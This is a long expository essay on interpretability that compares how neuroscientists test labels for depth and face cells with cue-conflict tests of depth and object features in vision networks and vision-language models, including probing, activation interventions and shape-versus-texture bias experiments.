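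Many cells in V1, the first area of the cortex to combine input from the two eyes, respond to the disparity of such dots. Each cell responds most strongly to a particular disparity within its receptive field, a small region of the visual field. According to *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map*, one of the groups that discovered these cells proposed them as the neural basis of stereopsis, or depth vision from two eyes, but added that higher visual areas would still have to sort out the information.

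In 1997, Cumming and Parker tested these cells with stimuli that have disparity but do not produce depth. In an anti-correlated stereogram, one eye's picture is the photographic negative of the other's, so every white dot in one matches a black dot in the other. The dots keep their positions, so the disparity is unchanged. Hibbard, Scott-Brown and colleagues (2014) found that people see no depth in such patterns, whether the dots are static or changing (*Depth Perception Not Found in Human Observers*). The V1 cells Cumming and Parker recorded in monkeys still responded to the disparity.

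The standard model of these cells, the binocular energy model, shows how this can happen. Let L be the output of a filter applied to the left eye's image and R the output of a matching filter for the right eye. In simplified form, the cell's response is

(L + R)² = L² + R² + 2LR.

Averaged over many dot patterns, L² and R² are the same at every disparity. Only the product LR changes, and it is largest when the dots in the two images line up at the cell's preferred offset. Replacing the right image with its negative turns R into −R:

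(L − R)² = L² + R² − 2LR.

The tuning curve flips, so a cell that fired most at a near disparity now fires least there. According to *Stereo Vision, Models of*, Cumming and Parker found that the tuning of real V1 cells does flip but also gets weaker, which the basic model does not predict.

If these cells signalled depth, an animal looking at an anti-correlated pattern should see near and far reversed. But people see no depth in it, so researchers narrowed the label and now usually describe V1 cells as computing a local correlation between the two eyes' images. This argument assumes that monkeys see these patterns as people do. It also depends on the pattern, because *Robust natural depth for anticorrelated random dot stereogram for edge stimuli* reports that people see depth in some anti-correlated stimuli.

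A complementary test changes the perceived depth while keeping the cell's input constant. The two eyes' views of a repeating pattern, such as striped wallpaper, can be matched in several ways, and the pattern's edges help determine which match a viewer sees. *Contextual effects on binocular matching are evident in primary visual cortex* describes an experiment on 117 V1 cells in two macaques that altered perceived depth without altering the image inside the receptive field. The cells' activity hardly changed. This pattern may have exceptions, since the same paper reports that context does affect binocular matching in V1.

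The label "local correlation" also needed qualifying. In a half-matched stereogram, half of the dots have partners of the same contrast and half have partners of the opposite contrast, so the net correlation is zero. People still see depth in these patterns, so some researchers proposed a separate matching computation beyond V1. Henriksen, Read and Cumming (2016), in *Neurons in Striate Cortex Signal Disparity in Half-Matched Random-Dot Stereograms*, recorded from V1 in monkeys and found that the cells do signal disparity in these patterns. This could happen because the correlation inside a small receptive field varies from one dot pattern to the next. If a cell amplifies positive correlations more than negative ones, its responses would not average out to zero. Henriksen and colleagues concluded that V1 cells provide the initial substrate for depth perception, although their responses are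 not the same as perceived depth.

Cells' responses match perception more closely at later stages of the visual system. *Responses to interocular disparity correlation in the human cerebral cortex* notes that the proportion of cells responding to anti-correlated patterns falls from one stage to the next. *Effects of cortical damage on binocular depth perception* states that responses in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of object vision, correspond to perceived stereoscopic depth.

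Eye position is another correlate to remove. V1 cells respond to absolute disparity, which changes when the eyes turn to a nearer or farther point, even if nothing in the scene moves. Relative disparity, the difference between two objects' absolute disparities, does not change. *Cognitive penetrability of scene representations based on horizontal image disparities* places the first representation of relative disparity in V2, the next visual area.

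### The same depth from a different cue

A cell that ignores anti-correlated dots could still be only a disparity cell. To be labelled "depth" or "slant", it should keep its preference when another cue supplies the same information. For example, an experimenter can show a slanted surface without disparity by using a texture gradient, where the elements of a pattern get smaller and more crowded towards the far side.

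*Neuroimaging of amblyopia and binocular vision* lists the caudal intraparietal area, in the parietal lobe, among the places where cells encode orientation in depth. In 2002, Tsutsui and colleagues tested cells there with texture gradients. Many cells preferred a particular slant when texture alone indicated it, and the preference held across different texture patterns. Most of these cells were also sensitive to disparity gradients. Sensitivity to both cues is much better evidence that the cells encode slant than disparity tuning alone, because texture and disparity gradients have little in common as images.

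Results from the middle temporal area (MT), which is best known for processing motion, were less consistent. In 2013, Nadler and colleagues compared disparity with motion parallax, the relative movement of near and far objects as an observer moves. Most MT cells distinguished near from far with either cue. But only 56% of cells had the same preference for both, and the other 44% preferred near with one cue and far with the other.

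If the two preferences were unrelated, about half the cells would agree by chance, so 56% is only slightly above chance. Someone who labelled an MT cell "near" from its disparity tuning would be wrong about its parallax tuning almost half the time. Testing only whether a cell responds to both cues would not reveal this disagreement, because cells with opposite preferences also respond to both.

### What face cells respond to

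Since the work of Gross and colleagues around 1970, researchers have known of cells in the monkey inferotemporal cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects. Definitions of a face cell differ. Rolls and Tovee (1995) describe cells that respond more than twice as strongly to the best face as to the best non-face stimulus. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, used an index based on average responses,

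FSI = (r_f − r_nf)/(r_f + r_nf),

where r_f is a cell's mean response to faces above its background rate, and r_nf is the same for other objects. They required a value above 0.5, which for positive responses means that faces drive the cell more than three times as strongly.

Either criterion depends on which non-faces the experimenter showed. A face is a roundish shape with dark spots, and few objects in a typical test set fit that description, so a cell that responds to the shape could pass as a face cell. Harvard Brain Science Initiative's *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces* uses an imaginary "tennis neuron" to illustrate the difference between encoding a category and encoding visual features. If the neuron encoded the category, it would fire for a racket and a ball but not for a lemon, even though the lemon looks more like the ball than the racket does.

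Bardon and colleagues looked for images that drive a face cell as strongly as a face does without looking like one. They used XDream, an algorithm that searches for such images while researchers record from the cell. An image-generating network produces pictures, the monkey sees them, and the algorithm uses the cell's responses to choose the next batch. Over many rounds, the pictures "evolve" to drive the cell more strongly. One cell fired at 26 spikes per second above background for human faces and at 64 for its evolved images.

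The researchers then showed people 39 images evolved for face cells and 47 evolved for cells that preferred other objects. Participants said whether they saw a face, rated each image for "faceness", and clicked on the mouth, guessing if they had to. When people see the same face, their clicks should land close together, so the entropy of the click positions should be low.

| Images | "There is a face" | Faceness, from 1 to 5 | Entropy of clicks |
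|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Face photographs redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Evolved for face cells | 19% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Evolved for other cells | 11% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 | 2.6 |

As a control, the redrawn photographs show that the generator can produce recognisable faces, so its odd style does not explain the low scores. For natural images, the average correlation between a face cell's firing and the images' faceness ratings was 0.44, which seemed to support the label. The evolved images did not fit this pattern, since they produced very high firing but received very low ratings.

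The obvious weakness is that the cells were from monkeys but the judges were human, and monkeys may see faces where people don't. The 19% is also not negligible, since images evolved for face cells looked slightly more like faces than the other evolved images did.

Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, used pictures of objects that look like faces to people, such as a bag whose buckles resemble eyes. They matched each picture with one of the same kind of object with no illusory face. They recorded from 371 sites in eight monkeys, then cut each picture into quarters and shuffled the quarters, which kept the parts but destroyed the arrangement of two eyes above a mouth. After the shuffling, people's ratings of how easily they could see a face dropped from 7.2 to 1.8 out of 10.

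Shuffling affected the cells less than it affected people. Sharma and colleagues measured how well responses separated face-like objects from their controls with d′, the difference between the two averages in units of standard deviation. After shuffling, the face cells kept 37% of their original d′ in central inferotemporal cortex and 57% further forward. People who said they never mentally reassembled the pieces kept about 15%. Shown separately, the quarters containing the "eyes" preserved 75% to 78% of the cells' selectivity but only about 15% of people's. The cells seem to respond largely to generic parts, such as dark holes or round shapes, whereas people need the parts in the right arrangement.

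This fits older findings from a face patch further back in the brain, whose cells Bardon and colleagues left out of their main analysis. Those cells respond to a single eye, and they respond almost as strongly to a face outline containing only one eye as to a complete face.

Vinken, Prince and colleagues, in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, showed that a cell's responses to hundreds of non-face objects predict how strongly it prefers faces. Colour and simple shape measures did not predict this preference, but information from networks trained to recognise general objects did. Sharma and colleagues fitted a model to responses to ordinary objects only, then used it to predict each site's selectivity for illusory faces. The predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.71 in central inferotemporal cortex and 0.76 further forward. On this view, a face cell has a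 preferred direction in a space of general visual features, and faces lie far along it.

### The case for a face-specific code

The general view makes a testable prediction. If a cell has one preferred direction, then a researcher who estimates it from faces should get the same answer as one who estimates it from other objects. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested this with 310 cells in one face patch and 153 in another, from three monkeys. For their main recordings, they described 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects with 60 numbers each, taken from a layer of the image network AlexNet. They then fitted each cell's response as

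r = c·f,

where f is the list of numbers for an image and c is the cell's preferred direction, or axis. This is the same form as a feature f(x)·u in a neural network, except that the researchers had to estimate the weights.

The researchers fitted one axis to the responses to objects and another to the responses to faces. Averaged over the whole response, the two axes were almost uncorrelated. The correlation between their weights was 0.16 on the dimension along which images varied most and −0.07 on the next. The face axes could not predict responses to objects, nor could the object axes predict responses to faces.

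The time course explains much of this. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, the axes agreed, and both pointed towards faces. After that, the object axis stayed the same, but the face axis changed in under 20 milliseconds. In 62% of cells in the first patch, the face axis clearly reversed along the two main dimensions. The cells also became sensitive to finer differences between faces, such as the spacing of the eyes. With enough cells, the later responses identified individual faces better than the early ones did.

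Faces may be so unlike the other objects that a model fitted to objects would predict badly for faces even if the cell had a single axis throughout, as the general view holds. To test this, Shi and colleagues ran the same analysis on AlexNet's units, which have a single axis by construction, and got correlated axes for faces and objects. They also checked whether any strong response would cause the change in axis. The axis did not change for animal bodies without visible faces, even though these drove the cells harder than some faces did. It did change for some degraded faces that drove the cells only weakly.

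In its early phase, the code works much as Vinken and colleagues describe. Earlier comparisons of faces with objects had not tracked tuning over time. The phrase "general visual features" describes how these cells separate faces from other things well, but it describes how they later separate one face from another less well. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University, goes further in The Transmitter's *switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate* and argues that the field should abandon strict definitions of tuning, in which a cell has one fixed response.

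It is less clear what triggers the switch. Human and monkey faces triggered it reliably, dog faces inconsistently, and illusory faces had a weaker effect. This pattern is closer to a category than anything in the early responses. But "face" is now a label for the trigger, and the same objection applies to it. XDream images would be a good test because they drive face cells strongly but hardly look like faces to people.

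### What changes when the subject is a network

Researchers changed the cells' labels when an experiment removed one correlate and kept the others. Reversing the contrast of one eye's image removed perceived depth but kept disparity, and shuffling the quarters of a picture removed the arrangement of its parts but kept the parts. Hu and colleagues treat the history of face cells as a warning for interpretability, because even lesion and stimulation experiments, which showed that the cells matter for perceiving faces, did not establish what the cells compute.

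The same tests are far easier to run on a network, because a researcher can read every unit in a layer, while an electrode reaches a small and possibly unrepresentative sample of cells. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in one layer of untrained networks with random weights responded significantly more to faces than to other images. Chance would produce a few dozen at the criterion used, so most of these units do respond to something in the face pictures. With so many units to choose from, finding one that prefers faces is weak evidence for the label. Running the conflict test on all the candidates and reporting how many pass is more informative.

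Measurements from a network also contain little noise. Shi and colleagues showed their main test images about 30 times each to get stable averages, but a network normally gives the same activation for the same image every time. Very small effects are therefore visible, and height in the frame will almost always affect a "depth" feature at least slightly, so the researcher has to decide how large an effect would make the label wrong.

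The supply of stimuli is also practically unlimited. XDream has to find its images within the recording time, but with a network, researchers can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter a feature's response, then adjust the image accordingly for thousands of steps. The resulting images can be very strange, though, and a feature's response to them may reveal little about its response to ordinary photographs.

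The experiments on face cells also suggest fitting a feature's tuning separately for different kinds of image, which takes little effort in a network. Suppose a feature's activation rises with nearness for furniture and falls with nearness for people. If furniture is more common in the test set, the overall curve will still rise, and "near" will look like a good label even though the feature responds less to people as they get nearer.

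## Depth features tested with conflicting cues

A cue-conflict experiment can determine whether the "depth" feature responds to distance or to low position in the image, because it uses pictures with near objects placed high and far objects placed low, arrangements that are rare in photographs.

### The two-by-two design

The simplest version uses four sets of images, which combine two distances with two heights in the frame and keep everything else the same. Here are invented mean activations for one feature:

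| | Low in the frame | High in the frame | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Far | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Mean | 7.5 | 2.5 | |

The depth effect is the mean for near objects minus the mean for far ones, 5.5 − 4.5 = 1. The height effect is 7.5 − 2.5 = 5. The feature responds to distance, but five times as strongly to height in the frame, so "low" is a better label than "near".

On ordinary photographs, the same feature would look like a decent depth feature. In the photographs that Zou and Marttinen used, the lower of two objects was the nearer one in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in height. At that rate, the mean activations are

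near: 0.763 × 8 + 0.237 × 3 ≈ 6.82
far: 0.237 × 7 + 0.763 × 2 ≈ 3.19

The difference is 3.63, and distance accounts for only 1 of it. Height accounts for the other 2.63, which is 5 × (0.763 − 0.237). A feature with the same height effect and no depth effect would still be 2.63 higher for near objects.

The difference is very different for other mixtures of the four sets. In a consistent set, where the near object is always the low one, it is 8 − 2 = 6. In a conflict set, where the near object is always the high one, it is 3 − 7 = −4, so the feature ranks the far object as nearer. In a decorrelated set, where all four combinations are equally common, it is 1, the depth effect.

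The effects of distance and height on a feature's activation may not be additive. Suppose the activation is 8 for objects that are both near and low, and 2 for all others. The average effects of distance and height are then both 3, as if the feature responded equally to each. But the difference between near and far is 6 for low objects and zero for high ones, so the label "near" is wrong for objects in the upper half of the picture. The effect of distance is therefore worth reporting separately at each height.

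Every extra cue doubles the number of image sets. Varying size, focus and texture as well would take 32 sets, so most experiments vary only one or two cues. Apparent size is also hard to vary on its own, because an object of physical height H at distance Z has a height in the picture of h = fH/Z, where f is the camera's focal length. A ball six metres away must be twice as big as one three metres away to look equally large. Making apparent size independent of distance therefore makes physical size depend on distance. This does little harm with plain balls and boxes, because a network could hardly work out their physical size without knowing their distance. But it creates a new conflict with cars or cups, which come in familiar sizes.

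### Networks that estimate distance

In an early use of this logic, van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, tested networks that turn one street photograph into a depth map, which is an estimate of distance at every pixel. Such a network could estimate the distance of a car in two ways:

Z = fH/h
Z = fY/(y − y_h)

The first uses the car's apparent height h and requires a good estimate of its real height H. The second uses y, the vertical position in the image where the car meets the road, along with the camera's height above the ground, Y, and the position of the horizon, y_h. It requires a flat road and a camera at a known height and angle. Both sets of conditions roughly hold in KITTI, the dataset used in the experiment, which was filmed from a moving car.

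The researchers cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into free spaces in other KITTI images, at one to three times their original distance. In the control images, the car both shrank and moved towards the horizon, as it would on a real road. In the other two sets of images, only its size or only its position changed. A network called MonoDepth estimated distance fairly well from position alone, with a slight overestimate. When only the size changed, its estimate stayed the same. Three other networks, trained in different ways, also showed no sign of using size alone.

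Relying on position makes a network sensitive to the camera's angle. When Van Dijk and de Croon imitated a tilt by cropping the image higher or lower, the depth maps reflected only part of the shift in the horizon, and the estimated distances of obstacles changed. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered only MonoDepth, they pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, and neither could be distinguished from the road surface in the depth map. When they added a shadow underneath, both objects appeared. The network apparently needed a strong edge where an object touches the ground.

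These experiments measured only the network's output, not its internal features. MonoDepth could have had a feature for apparent size that its output did not depend on, or a feature for distance that something else overrode. The results also do not hold for all depth networks. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* (Mortimer, 2023) repeated the tests on a transformer network called DPT, which did much better than MonoDepth in several of them.

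You, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, did look at internal units, but without conflicting cues. They divided distance into 64 ranges and averaged each unit's activation over all the pixels in each range. Their selectivity index has the same form as the one for face cells:

DS = (R_max − R_rest)/(R_max + R_rest),

where R_max is the size of the largest average response and R_rest is the mean size of the others. Random responses would give about 1/3, because the largest of 64 random values is close to the maximum and the rest average about half of it. The units of one network scored 0.43 on test images. Switching off the most selective units first damaged the network's accuracy faster than starting with the least selective. The researchers then trained a version in which they had assigned each unit a range of distances, and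 selectivity rose to 0.75 with no loss of accuracy.

All these averages came from ordinary indoor pictures, so a unit that responds to the bottom of the frame would also have a preferred range of distances. Switching units off does not rule this out, because it tests whether the model uses the units, not whether they track depth.

### Which cues the depth features of DINOv2 need

DINOv2 learned from photographs without any information about distance, yet a simple readout of its activations gives good depth maps. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such models contain the depth cues that people use. The researchers trained small probe networks on the activations of 20 vision models to perform six tasks, such as locating the horizon, matching a shadow to its object, and deciding whether something partly hides an object. Models that did well on these tasks also tended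 to support good depth estimates. DINOv2 ranked among the top five, though no model did best on every task. In the texture task, the probe had to judge which of two regions on a patterned surface was nearer, and the researchers flipped the images at random so that the higher region was not always the farther one.

Danier and colleagues established a readout claim about whole layers. Fel and colleagues worked with the individual features of their SAE. To find the ones that matter for depth, they started from a linear probe that predicts depth from the activations A using weights W. The SAE approximates A as ZD, where Z holds the feature activations and D holds the dictionary directions. The prediction then becomes

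AWᵀ ≈ Z(DWᵀ),

which gives every feature its own weight in the depth estimate. A feature's importance is this weight multiplied by its mean activation. The score measures an average contribution, so a feature that added the same amount to every patch could rank highly without distinguishing near from far.

They measured how the activations of the 100 most important features changed under five manipulations of the image. A local median blur suppressed shadows, and a blur of the whole image removed fine detail. High-pass filtering left mainly geometric patterns, edge enhancement preserved contours, and warping distorted the perspective. Features that reacted alike formed the three families mentioned earlier. Features for perspective lines were sensitive to warping and high-pass filtering, features for texture changes to both kinds of blur, and features for shadows mainly to the median blur.

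The five manipulations identify the image properties that a feature needs far better than a set of top images can. But they only remove or distort cues, and never replace one cue with another that gives the same distance. If a feature stops responding when warping destroys the converging lines of a street, it could be a distance feature that relies on perspective or a feature for converging lines. To tell these apart, one could paint converging lines on a flat wall that faces the camera, where they no longer indicate distance. One could also remove the lines and convey the same distance through shadow or texture, as in the experiments on cells that keep their preferred slant when the cue changes.

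Many of the 100 features were sensitive to several manipulations. These are the best candidates for combining cues into an estimate of distance, but they could also be ordinary edge or texture features, since both kinds of blur damage fine detail. A follow-up would need to record activations across the whole picture, because DINOv2 has features that fire everywhere except on the object they depend on.

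Suitable images for such a follow-up already exist. Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026), in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs via Depth Ordering*, rendered scenes with five objects of the same kind, four at one distance and a fifth either farther away and larger or nearer and smaller. From a certain camera position, the fifth object looks just like the others, and the picture contains none of the nine depth cues they studied. They then added cues singly or in pairs. For instance, raising the camera separates the objects by height in the frame, moving it sideways makes them overlap, and opening the aperture blurs whatever is out of focus. They could not add linear perspective alone, because raising the camera to reveal it also introduces the height cue.

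A feature for distance should respond differently to the odd object whichever cue is present, and should respond equally to all five objects when there is no cue. Any difference in the cue-free pictures would indicate an artefact, since they give no basis for judging depth. Liu and colleagues used the images only to test the answers of twelve vision-language models, which reply in text to a picture and a written question. The models were right 47% to 56% of the time, no better than guessing, while a specialised depth network did better. The newest of the twelve dates from 2025. A single cue may have been too little for these models, so a feature that failed on such images would be hard to interpret unless the same network could use the cue in some other way.

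### Answers that follow the position in the frame

Vision-language models do much better than chance on pictures with more cues, but partly by relying on height in the frame. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) sorted the depth questions from two existing tests by whether the farther object was also higher in the frame. In EmbSpatial-Bench, it was higher in 80.9% of questions and lower in 10.7%, and the rest were too close in height to classify, so a high overall score on such a test is weak evidence that a model judges distance. Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest model they tested, scored 73.3% when the farther object was higher and 41.7% when it was lower.

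Photographs in which the farther object is lower may also be harder for other reasons. Min and colleagues therefore rendered a tunnel whose floor, walls and ceiling are symmetrical around the camera's line of sight. An object can sit anywhere around the tunnel without changing its distance from the camera, so a near object may be on the ceiling and a far one on the floor. They moved two objects through 16 positions each and recorded the probability each model gave the right answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this probability averaged 0.78 when the farther object was higher and 0.36 when it was lower. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3-VL-235B, at 0.95 against 0.88.

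More spatial training did not reliably close the gap between the two kinds of picture. After two million extra examples, one small model, NVILA-Lite-2B, improved from near chance to 0.81 overall, but its gap grew from 0.03 to 0.13.

Zou and Marttinen tested eleven models from five families on both height and size. Their rendered scenes show two simple shapes in a room with a chequered floor, between 2.5 and 7 metres from the camera and at least a metre apart in depth. In consistent scenes, the nearer object looks larger and sits lower in the frame. In size-conflict scenes, the nearer object looks smaller and both objects sit at the same height. In position-conflict scenes, the nearer object sits higher and both objects look the same size. There are 500 scenes of each type. They measured size and height in the finished images and re-rendered any scene in which the intended relation did not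 hold. They also selected comparable pairs from photographs taken with a depth sensor.

Qwen3-VL-8B chose the nearer object in 94.4% of consistent scenes, 50.2% of size conflicts and 42.8% of position conflicts. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B fell from 98.6% in consistent scenes to 7.4% in position conflicts, so it nearly always chose the lower object when the cues conflicted. Larger models had the same problem, as did a model with extra training in spatial reasoning. The effect was smaller in photographs, where Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.0% in position conflicts.

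Position conflicts caused the larger drop in eight of the eleven models, but these drops reflect more than the effect of height. In a consistent scene, size and height both help the model. In a position conflict, height is misleading and size no longer helps. A score far below 50% is easier to interpret, because a model that merely lacked information about distance would score about 50%.

### A depth signal inside the models

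A wrong answer could mean that the model has no feature for distance, or that it has one and relies on something else. Min and colleagues looked for a confusion of height and distance in the activations. They asked each question twice, with the two objects in opposite order, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Averaging these differences over many pictures gave a vector μ for each relation, such as "far" or "above". Their index is

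¼[cos(μ_above, μ_far) + cos(μ_below, μ_close) − cos(μ_above, μ_close) − cos(μ_below, μ_far)].

The measure is zero if height and distance have unrelated directions, and positive if "above" points partly the same way as "far". Across 16 models and retrained variants, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.61.

These values are hard to interpret because the pictures came from EmbSpatial-Bench, where far objects are usually higher. Imagine a model with two perpendicular directions of equal strength, one for height and one for distance, whose activations contain both relations whichever one the question is about. Swapping the objects reverses both. Since the farther object is higher in 80.9% of the distance questions and lower in 10.7%, the average vector for "far" will contain the distance direction plus about 0.70 of the height direction. If the vector for "above" is purely the height direction, the cosine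 between them is

0.70/√(1 + 0.70²) ≈ 0.57,

and the index is 0.57 as well. A model that keeps height and distance perfectly separate could thus get a score near the top of the measured range. Comparing models on the same pictures is safer. RoboRefer, which builds on NVILA-Lite-2B and has had far more spatial training, scored 0.36 against the original model's 0.54, and it was also more accurate when height was misleading.

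Zou and Marttinen avoided this difficulty by fitting their probe to the decorrelated set. For a new pair of objects, the signal is z = v·d, where v is the probe's direction and d is again the difference between the average activations of A and B. A positive z means A is nearer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe was more than 97% accurate on rendered scenes in every layer of the language model above the input embeddings, and 83% to 92% accurate on photographs, depending on the layer. In the rendered position conflicts, the sign of z was correct for 99.0% of the questions, but the model answered only 42.8% of them correctly.

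A feature that followed only low position would have been wrong in every one of those scenes, so the result rules out that label for v. Height may still have an effect, however. In the two-by-two design, a feature with a depth effect of 5 and a height effect of 1 would also rank every conflict pair correctly, with a difference of 4 in the right direction. Measuring the remaining height effect would require the size of z as well as its sign.

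The probe might instead have relied on expectations about objects, such as cups being nearer than sofas. To check this, the researchers replaced the picture with a plain grey one and read the signal from the same patches. Accuracy on position conflicts in photographs fell from 82.6% to 40.3%, and using an unrelated photograph had a similar effect. The probe also got 84.4% right on pairs of object types that were absent from its training data, which is evidence against a memorised list of which objects are usually near. Its overall accuracy was almost the same, at 84.5%, because about 92% of the test pairs were of this unfamiliar kind.

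The drop to 40.3%, below chance, may be a remaining effect of height in the image. The grey test keeps the original patches, so information about their position remains. In a position conflict, the lower object is always the farther one, so a slight tendency to call low patches near would push accuracy below 50%. However, accuracy on the same test was 63% for rendered scenes, so any such tendency was not consistent.

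Several other depth cues were uncontrolled. The rendered room has a light at the camera and fog that thickens with distance, so nearer objects may be brighter and have more contrast. Its floor and walls also provide depth cues. A direction that encodes brightness or contrast might therefore do well in all the rendered conflicts. The patch-shuffling control leaves fog and shading intact. The photographs have no artificial fog, but their focus, texture and shadows can still vary with distance. The results thus support the claim that the direction encodes either distance or some cue other than apparent size and height in the frame. A simple next step would be to replace the fog and camera light with even lighting, or to reverse their relation to distance.

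Zou and Marttinen also looked for the signal at the last position of the input, just before the model produces its answer. In rendered scenes, probes at that position could hardly identify the nearer object, but they identified the letter of the correct option with up to 91.3% accuracy in Qwen3-VL-8B. By that stage, the information seems to have changed from a relation between objects into a choice between "A" and "B", so someone who looked only at the final position could easily miss a feature for depth order.

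### Strengthening the signal

To test whether the depth signal can affect the answer, Zou and Marttinen amplified it inside the model, an intervention they call write-back. They first computed z for the picture. Then they changed the activation vector h of every patch belonging to the two objects:

patches of A: h + α·m·sign(z)·v
patches of B: h − α·m·sign(z)·v

Here m is the average length of the activation vectors in that layer, and α sets the strength of the change. If the signal favours A as the nearer object, the change makes it favour A more. The change doesn't depend on the correct answer, so it also strengthens wrong signals. The researchers chose the layer and strength on separate images and then applied write-back to nine models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after write-back.

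| Model | Rendered, size conflict | Rendered, position conflict | Photographs, size conflict | Photographs, position conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54.8 → 88.8 | 34.8 → 75.4 | 74.2 → 77.5 | 68.8 → 75.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.2 → 90.8 | 42.8 → 71.4 | 77.5 → 78.9 | 75.0 → 80.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.6 → 85.0 | 45.0 → 84.4 | 75.6 → 76.1 | 69.4 → 77.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 42.0 → 83.6 | 7.4 → 47.0 | 53.1 → 65.1 | 46.5 → 61.8 |
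| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 43.8 → 77.6 | 48.8 → 77.4 | 66.5 → 72.7 | 68.8 → 73.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 44.2 → 73.2 | 23.2 → 48.6 | 66.5 → 68.4 | 54.9 → 53.5 |
| InternVL3-38B | 39.0 → 44.8 | 24.2 → 32.2 | 70.8 → 70.8 | 63.2 → 63.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 43.2 → 51.8 | 34.0 → 37.6 | 60.3 → 52.6 | 39.6 → 38.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 32.6 → 53.4 | 46.8 → 57.0 | 64.1 → 57.4 | 52.8 → 47.2 |

The gains in rendered scenes are large for the Qwen and LLaVA-OneVision models but small for InternVL3-38B and Gemma-4-12B. On photographs, write-back made both Gemma models worse. The depth signal read from one layer of Gemma-4-12B was right in 99% of rendered position conflicts, so being able to read the signal accurately did not guarantee that changing it would change the answer much. The method also does not improve depth judgements in general. On another test, CV-Bench, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 95.7% to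 93.5%.

The controls support a specific role for v in the models where write-back worked. In Qwen3-VL-8B, random directions barely changed the scores, and reversing v moved the answers the other way. Writing v at the final position instead of on the two objects had little effect. Telling the model not to rely on size and position made it slightly worse, and giving it a predicted depth map helped only a little.

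The size of the change limits what even the successful cases show. For Qwen3-VL-8B in rendered scenes, α was 1, so the researchers added a vector as long as the average activation vector in the layer. A change this large shows what the signal can do when amplified, but its normal influence may be much weaker. Without write-back, the model's preference between the two answers varied only weakly with z in rendered scenes, though it followed z more closely in photographs.

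The other limit is that an intervention can succeed even when the feature is wrongly labelled. Here v could be a direction for contrast, which correlates with distance in the rendered scenes.

Researchers nevertheless often change activations along a direction to argue that a model uses a concept. For instance, *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models attach a linear code for an object's location to the word that names it, and tested whether this code explains the models' spatial judgements.

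Another experiment shows how such evidence can mislead. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked models where one object was relative to another from the camera's point of view. They could read "above or below" from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's activations with 94% accuracy, better than "left or right" or "front or back", but the model answered only 59% of the above-or-below questions correctly. Strengthening the corresponding direction in the activations raised this to 79%. The accurate readout and the successful intervention would normally count as good evidence that the model had visual knowledge it was failing to use.

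Then the researchers replaced every picture with a grey one. The model still scored 60%, and strengthening the direction still added 19 points, compared with 21 with the real pictures. The intervention had mostly amplified a tendency that did not depend on the image, which Liao and colleagues describe as a default to "above". A constant default could not by itself let a probe tell the two answers apart so well, so the probe probably also used something else, such as the names of the objects. "Ceiling lamp" and "rug", for example, strongly suggest which object is higher.

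On the front-or-back questions, the model scored 31% with the real pictures and 45% with grey ones, so the real pictures made its answers worse. Asking which object was "closer" or "farther" did not fix this. Yet the same model correctly judged which object was closer to the camera on another test, and the researchers suspect that it had learned a conflicting convention for camera-relative directions. In seven of the eight models they checked, pushing the activations along the depth direction moved the probe's estimate and the model's answers in opposite directions. The sign of an intervention's effect can therefore depend on the question, so a reversed effect on one type of question does not make the label "depth" wrong.

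The grey-picture test is easy to run, and it would expose a supposed depth feature that depends only on the wording of the question. It cannot show whether a feature encodes an object's distance or its height in the frame, because a blank image removes both.

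## Object features tested with conflicting cues

A feature labelled "cat" might respond to a cat's outline, to its fur, to the sofas on which people photograph cats, or to the word "cat" on a tin of food. These usually occur together, as nearness and low position do, but unlike with distance, people can disagree about which of these properties belong to the concept. A steel sculpture of a cat has only the shape, and a close-up of tabby fur has only the texture. A conflict test can establish which property the feature responds to, and the label can then name that property.

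### A cat with an elephant's skin

Researchers don't have to guess the labels of some features. The last layer of an image classifier has one unit for each class, and training raises the "cat" unit's output on pictures of cats. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested what drives these outputs in four convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

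The researchers first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which keep an object's shape and remove its texture. The networks did far worse than people, but perhaps only because they had never seen drawings. So the researchers used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. From 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 categories, they made 1,280 conflict images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. All four networks had classified every source image correctly. If n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture, then

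shape bias = n_s/(n_s + n_t).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50's was 22.1%, and the other three networks' ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. This network had a shape bias of 81%, so the preference for texture was not built into this type of network.

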